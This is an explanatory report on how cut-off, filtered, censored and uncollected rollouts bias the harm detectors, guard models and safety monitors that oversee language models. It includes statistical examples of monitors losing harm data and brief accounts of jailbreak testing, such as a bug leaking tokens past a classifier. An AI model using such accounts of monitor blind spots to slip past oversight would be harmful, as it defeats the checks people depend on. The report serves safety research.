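# How cut-off, filtered and uncollected data bias learned harm detectors

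## What is a harm detector, and how do its training examples go missing?

A harm detector is a learned model that scores text or actions for harm. Companies that offer large language models to the public use harm detectors to check users' requests and the models' answers. Developers also use them during training, penalising outputs that the detector scores as harmful so that the model produces similar outputs less often. Almost every harm detector learns from examples of past behaviour that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the detector until its scores match these labels.

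A harm detector's training examples come from rollouts. A rollout, also called a trajectory, is a complete or partial run of a model, whether a single response, a conversation or an agent's sequence of actions. The worst rollouts are often missing from the record. The model may have refused, a filter may have cut the answer short, or the log may have expired before anyone read it. Statisticians had the same problem much earlier in surveys and clinical trials, where people who drop out tend to differ from those who stay, and most of the terms for it come from statistics.

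### Classifiers, reward models and blockers

A safety classifier reads a prompt or a response and classifies it by how safe it is. Engineers call the classifier a guard model when it is a fine-tuned language model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical one. It takes in a dialogue and a written safety policy, and returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" plus a category such as violence or self-harm. For a response, it also reports whether the model refused. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million samples, about 59% of them responses and the rest prompts. People labelled only a small part of the data. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for the rest, and their votes matched human labels with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged).

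A reward model also scores outputs, but its scores are used to train another model. It usually learns from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, and training pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Raters consider harmlessness among other things, and some developers train a separate reward model for it. Classifiers can serve the same purpose. The Qwen Team, for example, also used its guard model as a feedback signal in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A guard model that misses a kind of harm lets it through, but a reward model that misses the same harm can train another model to produce more of it.

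Learned blockers check an agent's actions before they take effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built one for agents learning to play Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent proposed an action that the person considered catastrophic, the person sent a safe action to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty. The software stored each game state, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. A neural network trained on these records then replaced the person. The researchers set its alarm threshold to let through almost no catastrophes, accepting some false alarms as a result.

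### From a request to a training set

Suppose a user asks a deployed chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The exchange must go through several steps before it can be used to train a detector.

An exchange can end before the model generates any text. *PGuard* (2026), a guard that runs inside the software serving the model, produces its verdict on the query before generation begins. An operator who blocks the query based on that verdict has a prompt but no response.

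If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* classifies this kind of refusal as a standard text response. The rollout is complete, but it contains nothing harmful and lacks the answer a less careful model would have given.

In other cases, the model starts to comply and a second system stops it. Streaming moderation means judging a response while the model is still producing it. When Anthropic's streaming classifiers intervene, the developer receives the prefix (the part of the response produced so far), a stop reason of "refusal" and a policy category such as "cyber". The prefix therefore survives, at least temporarily. The developer must then remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, to avoid further refusals. The documentation also recommends retrying the request on another model. Any finished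 answer in the log then comes from a different model than the one that was stopped.

The operator chooses whether to stop a rollout. *PGuard* lets an application report flagged content, interrupt it or steer the generation elsewhere. Reporting alone lets the rollout run to its natural end, while steering produces a continuation that the model would not have written by itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so a team that labels rollouts "harmful" just because they were stopped is recording suspicion rather than confirmed harm.

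Any data that exists by this stage may or may not be logged. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers retention of consumer chats, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers retention for the company's most capable models. Another Anthropic page covers zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not keep a business customer's text. OpenAI publishes comparable terms for its API, the interface through which developers use its models.

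| Traffic | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer chat that automated systems flag | Text for up to 2 years, safety scores for up to 7 |
| Anthropic, consumer chat that the user deletes | Text leaves storage within 30 days |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Text for 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires it; some organisations are exempt |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | Safety classifier results; no text, except to comply with law or combat misuse |
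| OpenAI API, default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may hold text and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No customer text in the abuse-monitoring logs, with an exception for suspected child abuse images |

A safety score can therefore remain after the text it describes is gone. Such scores can still be counted, but a classifier cannot learn from them without the text. Newer schemes further limit developers' access to the text. Under the system that OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the content, even when it is flagged, unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement in which the logs can sit in the customer's own cloud storage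 and the flags go to the customer's staff. In such cases the evidence exists, but the people who train the detector do not have it.

Human reviewers then see mostly what automated systems have flagged. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations with the company's most capable models, and Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of what can allow a reviewer to read one. Under OpenAI's "Safety Retention" setting, the company may keep and review what its classifiers detect. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Here the current detector makes that decision, since it largely determines which cases people judge. If it scored the hospital request as harmless, the text will probably be deleted before anyone reads it. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic would reduce this problem.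 OpenAI's terms for one private-retention option mention keeping "a sample of requests" in addition to the flagged ones, but for automated review.

The last step is choosing what goes into the training set. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use consumer conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules on misuse. But Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. So a business customer's harmful exchange can pass every earlier stage, with a reviewer's verdict attached, and still never become a training example.

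### Censored, truncated, filtered, never collected

Statisticians give different names to gaps that look alike from a distance.

Censoring means that a case is known to exist but observation of it ended at some point. For example, if a trial closes while a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, when a streaming stop cuts off an AI response after forty words, those words are logged but the rest is unknown.

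Truncation means that cases of a certain kind never enter the data, and nobody knows how many there were. If a pipeline passes only finished responses to the training team and keeps no count of the interrupted ones, the team's data is truncated. The chatbot's operator still has the partial responses, so the operator's data on the same events is censored instead.

Filtering is the deliberate removal of existing material, as when a developer removes pages about producing pathogens from a model's training text. The term refers to why the material is missing, whether or not anyone still knows what was removed. If the developer archives the removed pages, someone can later measure what is missing. If not, later users of the corpus are in the same position as the training team above.

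In non-collection, an example is missing because nobody ran the model in a way that would have produced it. The Qwen Team had this problem when gathering responses for its guard model. Safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output", so the team used base models, which have not had safety training, to generate the unsafe examples.

The word "truncated" often causes confusion because engineers and statisticians use it differently. Engineers commonly call an answer truncated when it stops at its maximum length. The sample code in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons, for example, prints "Response was truncated" in that case. A statistician would call the same answer censored, because it is in the data, its first part is readable and the point where it stopped is recorded. The term "cut-off" avoids this confusion.

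### Rubin's three classes

These names describe which data are missing, but how far the gap misleads a detector depends more on why they are missing. The standard way of sorting the reasons goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) by the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. He showed that, for likelihood-based and Bayesian inference, the analyst may do so when the data are "missing at random" and the parameters of the missingness process are distinct from those under study. Textbooks such as *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credit Rubin with dividing the reasons into three categories.

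X denotes everything the log records about a rollout, Y denotes whether the rollout was truly harmful, and R = 1 if Y was observed.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same number for every case. A disk failure that wipes one log in a hundred, regardless of content, is an example.
- **Missing at random, given what is recorded:** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). The gaps may be very uneven so long as the record accounts for the unevenness. Reviewers might read one English chat in ten and one Thai chat in a hundred, drawn by lot within each language, with the language on file.
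- **Missing not at random:** the chance of observing Y depends on Y itself, even among cases whose records are identical. A user deletes a chat because the dangerous advice in it worked. Another name for this is informative missingness.

The term "missing at random" misleads most people at first, because the gaps need not be random in the everyday sense. Specialists have also used it loosely. Seaman and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, distinguished a "realised" version, which concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, from an "everywhere" version, which covers every pattern that could have occurred. The third class consists of data that are not missing at random. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) points out that neither Seaman and colleagues nor Little's *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) appears to define this class separately. In general, the observed data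 alone cannot show whether data are missing at random, because checking would require the missing values.

Safety data tend to fall into the third class. Models, classifiers and people remove dangerous rollouts because those rollouts look dangerous, not because of accidents such as disk failures. Rollouts that look dangerous are more likely to be dangerous, so the missing cases differ from the remaining ones in the very property the detector has to learn.

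The lost endings can still be missing at random if the log keeps everything used to decide whether to stop. A streaming classifier uses only the prompt and the prefix, so if the log keeps both, two rollouts with the same recorded text had the same chance of being stopped, whatever would have followed. But logs seldom keep all the relevant information. Retention rules may delete the text and leave the score, a human overseer may act on an unrecorded hunch, and a user's reason for deleting a chat isn't logged. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that the property always holds relative to a particular set of variables. The same lost ending can therefore be missing at random for the provider with the full log but not for a team that receives a less complete export.

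They advise asking what caused each kind of case to go missing and defending that account on its merits, instead of assuming the convenient class by habit. They also show that adding a fully recorded variable to an analysis can break the assumption when it would otherwise hold, so a team cannot include every logged field in a correction and trust the result.

Most corrections for missing data require overlap, also called positivity, which means every kind of case must have some chance of being observed in full. Mathur and colleagues assume this. A guard with a fixed threshold can violate it, even if every stop is logged perfectly. *PGuard* flags a position whenever the estimated probability of an unsafe category reaches a set value. If the operator has chosen to interrupt at that point, no flagged response is observed in full.

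### Missing labels and missing outcomes

A gap in Y can mean two different things. The first is a missing label, where the text exists but nobody has judged it. The unflagged chat is in this state during its thirty-day retention period, when a reviewer with permission could label it in ten minutes.

When somebody steps in to prevent a harm, the outcome is missing and there is nothing to judge. In the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a catastrophe meant the agent's paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. When the overseer blocked a downward move, the paddle went elsewhere, so the stored label records a prediction of catastrophe that was never tested. The prediction was almost certainly right, since the zone was in plain view. An answer about a hospital's network that was cut off halfway is much harder to predict, because the next paragraph might have contained working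 attack code, or a warning and a refusal.

Adding reviewers cannot reveal what would have happened if a run had not been stopped. Someone would have to let the action go ahead in a setting where it can do no damage, or run the model again from the same prefix. A second run produces only one of many possible continuations, so it may differ from the one that the stop prevented.

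## When do missing examples bias a detector, and when are they harmless?

Whether missing training examples distort the risks a detector learns depends on why they are missing. A detector can still learn the right risks after losing nine tenths of its potential examples, but in other cases losing a few dozen can make it learn badly wrong ones. Missing examples can cause three separate problems. They can make the detector's risk scores too low or too high. They can leave it with no data on some kinds of rollout, so that its scores there are guesswork. They can also make a poor detector look good, because developers usually test a detector on records from the same source as its training data.

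### Gaps that the record explains

In the mildest situation, which Rubin called missing at random, the chance that a rollout's label enters the training set depends only on the recorded features X. Harmful and harmless rollouts with the same X then have the same chance of getting in, so their proportions do not change:

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X)

As before, Y = 1 means that the rollout was harmful and R = 1 means that someone observed Y.

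Suppose a provider handles 100,000 English chats, 2% of them harmful, and 100,000 Thai chats, 6% of them harmful. Reviewers read a random 10% of the English chats and a random 1% of the Thai chats. They find about 200 harmful chats among 10,000 in English and 60 among 1,000 in Thai, which gives the right rate for each language. A detector that takes language into account can therefore learn correct scores from these reviews. But the overall rate in the reviewed chats is 2.4% (260 of 11,000), while the true overall rate is 4%.

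Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a change in the mix of inputs between training and use while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Whether it does damage depends on the model. Suppose the true risk of an agent run is x², where x is the share of its steps that touch system files, and a developer fits a straight line by least squares. If the records are spread evenly over only the runs with x below 0.5, the line is about 0.5x − 0.04. It is off by at most about four percentage points in that range, but at x = 1, where every run ends in harm, it predicts a risk of 46%. A model with a squared term would recover the true curve from the same records.

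A model is well specified if it can represent the true relation between inputs and labels, and misspecified if it cannot. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable) does as well as any method can, up to minor factors, without reweighting or data from the setting where the model will be used. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, an unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which can be a bad one for the inputs the detector will be used on. They prove this for kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, so flexibility alone does not remove the problem.

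Extra capacity does seem to reduce the problem. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that it brings a model closer to being well specified, and they cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which reweighting affected a deep network only early in training. Guard models are large networks, so too little capacity is probably not their main weakness. But a very flexible model has the opposite problem, because many curves fit the lower half of the system-files example equally well, and the records can't be used to tell which one is also right in the upper half.

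### How selection on the outcome shifts the scores

Risk scores go wrong in a more basic way when harm itself affects a rollout's chance of staying in the data. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Write "kept" for R = 1. Among rollouts with features x,

P(harm | x, kept) = P(kept | x, harm) × P(harm | x) / P(kept | x)

P(no harm | x, kept) = P(kept | x, no harm) × P(no harm | x) / P(kept | x)

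Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(kept | x) and leaves the odds of harm, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Taking logarithms then gives

log-odds(harm | x, kept) = log-odds(harm | x) + log[P(kept | x, harm) / P(kept | x, no harm)]

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive this identity for data sets that analysts subsample on purpose. The last term is the entire bias. If harmful and harmless rollouts with the same features are equally likely to stay in the data, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the missing rollouts cause no bias, as with the Thai and English chats.

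Suppose 1,000 rollouts have identical recorded features and 200 of them are harmful. A filter removes nine in ten of the harmful rollouts and none of the others. The training set then contains 20 harmful and 800 harmless rollouts, so the detector learns a risk of 20 in 820, or 2.4%, when the true risk is 20%. The formula gives the same result. The true odds are 0.25, and a tenth of that is 0.025, which corresponds to a probability of 2.4%.

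The same filter distorts other risks by different amounts.

| True risk | Risk learned when 10% of harmful and all harmless cases remain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

Low risks shrink to about a tenth of their true size, while very high ones change little. The 90% row is the most worrying because an operator who blocks everything above 50% would let those rollouts through.

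If the filter removes the same share of harmful cases everywhere, the scores keep their order, and anyone who knows the retention rates for harmful and harmless cases can undo the shift in the scores. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit sick people at a much higher rate than healthy ones. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the theorem for logistic regression, a model in which the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In this model, selection on the outcome changes only the constant. The book adds that no other model of this type has this property.

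Safety filters rarely remove the same share of harmful answers for every kind of request. Suppose 40% of the answers to requests about breaking into networks are harmful, against 10% of the answers to requests for insults. The filter is good at spotting attack code, so it removes 95% of the harmful answers about networks but only 20% of the harmful insults. A detector trained on what remains learns a risk of 3.2% for network requests and 8.2% for insults, which reverses their order. In general, the better the old filter worked against some kind of harm, the lower the new detector will score it. Fithian and Hastie note that their identity still holds when the shift varies with x, but correcting for the shift then requires the retention rates for every kind of case.

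Sampling that changes everyone's odds by the same factor can still mislead a simple model. Fithian and Hastie describe a hypothetical disease in which eating oatmeal raises the risk for the tenth of the population with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. They fit a logistic regression that assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. When fitted to the whole population, the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates a factor of 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. In the full population, only people with a family history have risks large enough to influence the fit. Oversampling the sick raises everyone's odds, so people without a family history begin to influence it too. Subtracting the known shift afterwards does not correct the oatmeal estimate. A filter that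 removes harmful cases lowers the odds instead, but it also changes which cases dominate the fit.

A team can also make matters slightly worse by keeping the removed cases and marking them harmless. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the medical version, in which researchers record untested patients as healthy. A model trained on such records gives lower risks to groups that doctors seldom test. A safety team does the same when it counts every stopped run as harmless. In the filter example, recording the 180 removed rollouts as harmless would give 20 harmful cases in 1,000, or 2.0%.

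### Runs that stop early

A stopped run stays in the log up to the point where it stopped. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has a standard way to use such partial records. Kaplan and Meier introduced the method in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), with an example close to this one. A laboratory puts 100 items on test at the start of 1955. In the first year 70 fail, and in the second year 15 of the remaining 30 fail. At the start of 1956 the laboratory adds 1,000 more items, of which 750 fail before the study ends that December. The aim is to estimate the share of items that last two years.

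The difficulty lies with the 250 newer items that were still working when the study ended. Leaving them out gives 15 survivors among the 850 items whose two-year fate the laboratory knows, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their own method estimates each year separately. In the first year 280 of 1,100 items survive, or 25.5%. Of the 30 items under observation in the second year, half survive. Multiplying the two gives 12.7%. The 250 censored items contribute to the first figure and then drop out of the calculation without counting as failures. In general, the estimated chance of getting past time t without the event is

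S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which events occurred. Here d is the number of events at that time and n is the number of cases still under observation just before it.

The method assumes independent censoring, which means that people who leave observation have the same future risk as those who stay, given their recorded characteristics (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021, *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*). The laboratory's 250 items meet this assumption because their test stopped on a calendar date, regardless of their condition.

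Some evaluations of language models meet the assumption by design. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) runs dialogues of up to ten turns with models that handle both images and text, and records the first turn at which the safety score drops below a set level. A dialogue that stays above that level for all ten turns counts as censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same with agents and a limit of 20 steps. Within each evaluation, the limit is the same for every run and doesn't depend on what the model does. The curves are therefore sound up to the limit, but they don't cover later turns or steps.

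Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model must generate to one prompt before an unsafe one appears. For a model that rarely gives unsafe responses, that number might be in the millions, so most counts end when the sampling budget runs out. The budget can vary between prompts, but the researchers must set it from the prompt alone, before sampling starts. They warn that adjusting it in light of the responses would tie the stopping point to the outcome and invalidate the method's statistical guarantee.

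A safety monitor can bias the data by stopping risky runs before they cause harm. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 agent runs. 100 are risky, each with a 50% chance of causing harm at step 10 if nobody intervenes, and the other 900 never cause harm. A monitor stops 80 of the risky runs at step 5, and half of the remaining 20 cause harm. The log then contains 10 harms among 920 finished runs, a rate of about 1.1%. Without the monitor, there would have been 50 harms in 1,000 runs, a rate of 5%.

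The naive estimate from the finished runs is 10 in 920, or 1.1%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the same. All the observed harms occurred at step 10, when 920 runs were under observation, so the formula has only one factor, 1 − 10/920. The method assumes that the 80 stopped runs would have had the same rate of harm as the finished ones, which implies about one harm among them, when there would really have been about 40.

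If the monitor had stopped 80 runs at random, both estimates would have been right. About eight of the 80 would have been risky, and the remaining 92 risky runs would have caused about 46 harms in 920 runs, or 5%. The tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* advises that losing a small number of patients causes very little bias. That is reasonable for frequent events, but when harms are rare, a small loss can cause a large bias if it falls mostly on risky runs. In the original example, the monitor also stopped only 80 runs, or 8%, but they included 80% of the risky ones, and the estimate fell to less than a quarter of the true rate.

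Informative censoring can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is, and medical studies have examples of both. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond badly to a drug and move to another hospital. The study loses the patients most likely to give up the drug, so it underestimates how often people do. Piovani and colleagues describe the opposite error in COVID-19 studies where researchers censored patients on the day they left hospital. Those patients had recovered, but the analysis treated them as if they faced the same risk as patients still in hospital, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. Similarly, a monitor that stops dangerous runs makes agents look safer than they are, while one that stopped only plainly harmless runs to save money would make them look more dangerous.

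With the monitor running, ten of the 1,000 runs caused harm, so 1% is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how much damage the whole system does. The 5% figure describes the agent by itself, so it is the right one for a detector meant to judge the agent's behaviour and for anyone thinking of switching the monitor off.

### Why the log cannot settle whether censoring is independent

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that event times alone are not enough to test whether censoring is independent. He considered an animal exposed to several causes of death, each with its own potential survival time, the age at which that cause would have killed the animal if it were the only one. Researchers see only the earliest of these times and its cause. For an agent run, the two competing causes are a harmful act and a stop by the monitor.

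Tsiatis showed that, for any observed pattern of times and causes, some model with fully independent causes reproduces it exactly. Other models with dependent causes also reproduce it but imply different risks. A good fit between the data and an independent model is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, although Tsiatis noted that researchers often found such a fit reassuring.

Suppose a second developer has 1,000 agent runs that all carry the same 1.1% risk of harm at step 10, and a monitor that stops 80 of them at random at step 5. This developer's log will also contain 80 stops at step 5 and about ten harms among the 920 finished runs. The 1.1% estimate is correct for the second developer but wrong by a factor of more than four for the first. No one could tell the two cases apart from the recorded steps, stops and harms, even with a million more runs.

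The error can be large. In a simple numerical example from Tsiatis, an animal facing only one cause of death has a 37% chance of living past age 10. If that cause and a second one are moderately dependent, an analyst who assumes they are independent will estimate the chance at 14%.

Kaplan and Meier had already pointed out in 1958 that times and causes alone cannot demonstrate dependence. They noted that researchers usually have other information, and suggested using it to find groups in which losses and deaths are closer to independent. In the agent example, a log field marking the risky runs would identify such a group, because the monitor's choice of which 80 to stop may have been arbitrary within it. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds once characteristics are recorded. The conditions apply to models in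 which a characteristic multiplies the rate of events by a constant, and to models in which it stretches or compresses the time scale. The choice of model is itself an assumption that researchers have to defend. Corrections that use such information come later in the report.

### Selective labels and the loss of overlap

Stopped runs are a case of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random. A model trained on released defendants learns their risk, and its developer may then apply it to all defendants.

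*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) states the problem in symbols. If D = 1 marks the cases that a person let through, the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), but its users want P(Y | X). The two are equal if the decision depended only on the recorded features, X. People often use unrecorded information too. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made small loans, where the loan officers could act on "intangibles" that the database did not capture. An applicant who got a loan and one who did not could have identical records but different chances of repaying.

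Overlap can fail even when the record is complete. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels routinely violate it, because the decisions that hide outcomes are attempts to predict those outcomes. The cases that are easiest to predict are never let through. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so more court records would not show how they behave on bail.

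A guard that interrupts every response scoring above a fixed threshold, say 0.8, creates the same gap. With a complete log, the equation for harmless gaps still holds, but only where data remain, and there are none above 0.8. Chang and Wiens call the result "holes" in the training data. Regions where cases are almost never observed are also a problem. An analyst can compensate for missing cases by giving more weight to observed cases that were less likely to be observed, but the estimates become very unstable as that likelihood approaches zero.

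In the agent example, a better monitor could remove every example of harm from the log. Suppose the monitor improves and stops all 100 risky runs at step 5. The log now contains 900 finished runs and no harm, so every harm estimate from the finished runs is zero, even though the agent is no safer than before. A detector trained on this log would have no example of harm to learn from, and if the developer then replaced the monitor with the detector, the harm rate would go from zero to 5%.

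Lack of overlap and biased scores where data remain are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. The filter that kept one harmful rollout in ten left every kind of case in the data, but still made a 20% risk look like 2.4%. The guard with its threshold at 0.8 left the risk estimates below the threshold correct, but left no observed cases above it. Knowing the retention rates would let us correct the filter's error by reweighting, but not the guard's, because there are no cases above the threshold to reweight.

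### Test results that flatter the detector

Developers normally check a detector by comparing its scores with the labels on held-out data. If that data has the same gaps as the training data, a biased detector can pass the check. For example, the detector that learned a risk of 2.4% from the filtered rollouts will look perfectly calibrated on 820 new rollouts that remain after the same filter, because about 20 of them (2.4%) will be harmful. Among 1,000 unfiltered rollouts, 200 (20%) will be harmful. Recall measured on the filtered set is also unreliable, because it doesn't count the harmful cases that the filter removed.

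*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that the error rate on labelled cases can differ from the true error rate even with an infinitely large sample. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more formally that, under selective labels, no one can determine a model's average loss over the whole population without further assumptions.

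Missing examples weaken mathematical guarantees in the same way. Learning theory provides bounds on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data, and the usual bounds assume that all the examples are drawn independently from one population. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*, examine a bank that starts with a random sample of borrowers, sets a minimum credit score and afterwards learns only about applicants above it. They found that the existing bounds fail to describe how well the resulting model generalises, and derived new ones that treat applicants above and below the minimum score separately.

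De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden failure in 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the county observes the outcome (whether a child is placed outside the home within two years) only for those. The researchers made a partly synthetic version of the data in which workers screened out every case except the ones they were most likely to pursue, and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the investigated cases inaccurately scored the cases that workers had confidently and correctly screened out. Testing on investigated cases did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the researchers added the screened-out cases to the test set, with the workers' decisions as labels.

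The same check found little in the county's real data. Workers had confidently dismissed few calls, and the model rated most of those low-risk, broadly agreeing with the workers. So extrapolation can succeed, but the test on investigated cases gave similar results whether it did or not.

Disagreements between a new detector and an old one are easier to check when the new one is stricter. D'Amour's lender could easily check cases where a model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, because the repayment record showed who was right. When the model would have granted a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record. Similarly, if a new guard model flags a response that the old one let through, a reviewer can read the response and judge it. If the new guard would have passed a response that the old one cut off, the text needed to judge it was never written.

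## What do classifiers miss when a response is cut off?

The end of a response can decide whether it is harmful. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe a response that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for readers who want to poach anyway. A classifier that reads the whole response can easily recognise it as harmful, but one that has to decide after two sentences has read only a warning against poaching.

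### Whole-response classifiers on unfinished text

Most guard models learn from finished responses with one label each, but some developers run them on a response as it grows, treating every prefix as a complete answer. Li and colleagues measured how much this lowers macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. They fine-tuned four models on finished responses, then tested each on finished responses and on growing prefixes. In the prefix test, a response counted as harmful once a set number of its prefixes had scored above a threshold.

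| Model | Macro F1, finished responses | Macro F1, growing prefixes | Harmless responses flagged on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 37% |

The main problem is false alarms. On prefixes, the largest model caught 98% of the harmful responses, up from 92% on finished ones, but the share of harmless responses it flagged rose from 7% to 37%. A classifier that checks a 400-word response as it grows has several hundred chances to raise a false alarm, instead of one. Prefixes also differ from the training texts, which were all complete. The best rule the researchers found for this model flagged a response when ten prefixes scored above 0.9. It was also the strictest rule they tried, so a stricter one might have done better.

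A developer might try to close the gap by training on responses that a guard has already stopped, since a deployed system produces plenty of them. Suppose the guard stops the poaching response at "However". The log then contains only the warning and that word. The guard might stop another response at the same place when it was about to explain why poor villagers poach. The two records look alike, so a new classifier trained on them learns where the old guard stopped, including its mistakes. The logs also leave out the guide itself, so the classifier has no example of such text if a user later gets the model to skip the warning and begin with the first step.

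Much of the harm in a response can come after the point where it is cut off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a field. One report appeared to contain such a jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier flagged the output.

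### Two ways to label a prefix

Developers can avoid the problem by cutting training prefixes from responses whose endings they have. They still have to decide how to label each prefix. Take the sentence "Reading your neighbour's post is illegal, but if you insist, start by steaming the envelope open." Two systems would probably label it like this:

| Text so far | Constitutional Classifiers | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
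|---|---|---|
| "Reading your neighbour's post is illegal," | harmful | safe |
| "… but if you insist, start by" | harmful | safe |
| "… steaming the envelope open." | harmful | unsafe |

Sharma and colleagues give every prefix the label of the finished output. If y is that label and pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens, training minimises

BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

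plus a term that keeps the model good at predicting the next token. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. The word "Reading" therefore counts as harmful on its own, because of what comes 15 words later.

Suppose the training data also contains a harmless sentence: "Reading your neighbour's post is illegal, but if a letter reaches you by mistake, return it." The first eight words are the same, but here they are labelled "harmless". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training pushes the score for such a shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless. With more examples, the score approaches the share of training responses with that opening that become harmful. This would be a useful forecast if the training data had the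 same mix of harmful and harmless responses as real traffic, but safety training sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful ones.

Sharma and colleagues partly counter this by changing the score during training. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually replace each position's own score with the highest score so far, because a service that has stopped a response cannot undo the stop. A false alarm on an early word then counts against the classifier at every later word.

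Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to positions that their classifier scores as more harmful. The classifier is a linear probe, a simple model that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. It produces a log-odds score zₜ at each position, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and they weight the penalty there in proportion to exp(zₜ). Suppose the probe scores the opening of the harmful sentence at −4 and "steaming the envelope open" at +4. Each position in that phrase then counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening, so the label "harmful" hardly affects the opening. The harmless sentence has no high scores, so its opening keeps its normal weight and the probe learns to score it as harmless.

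The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers removed both the weighting and the averaging, and least often when they kept both. But they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeeded.

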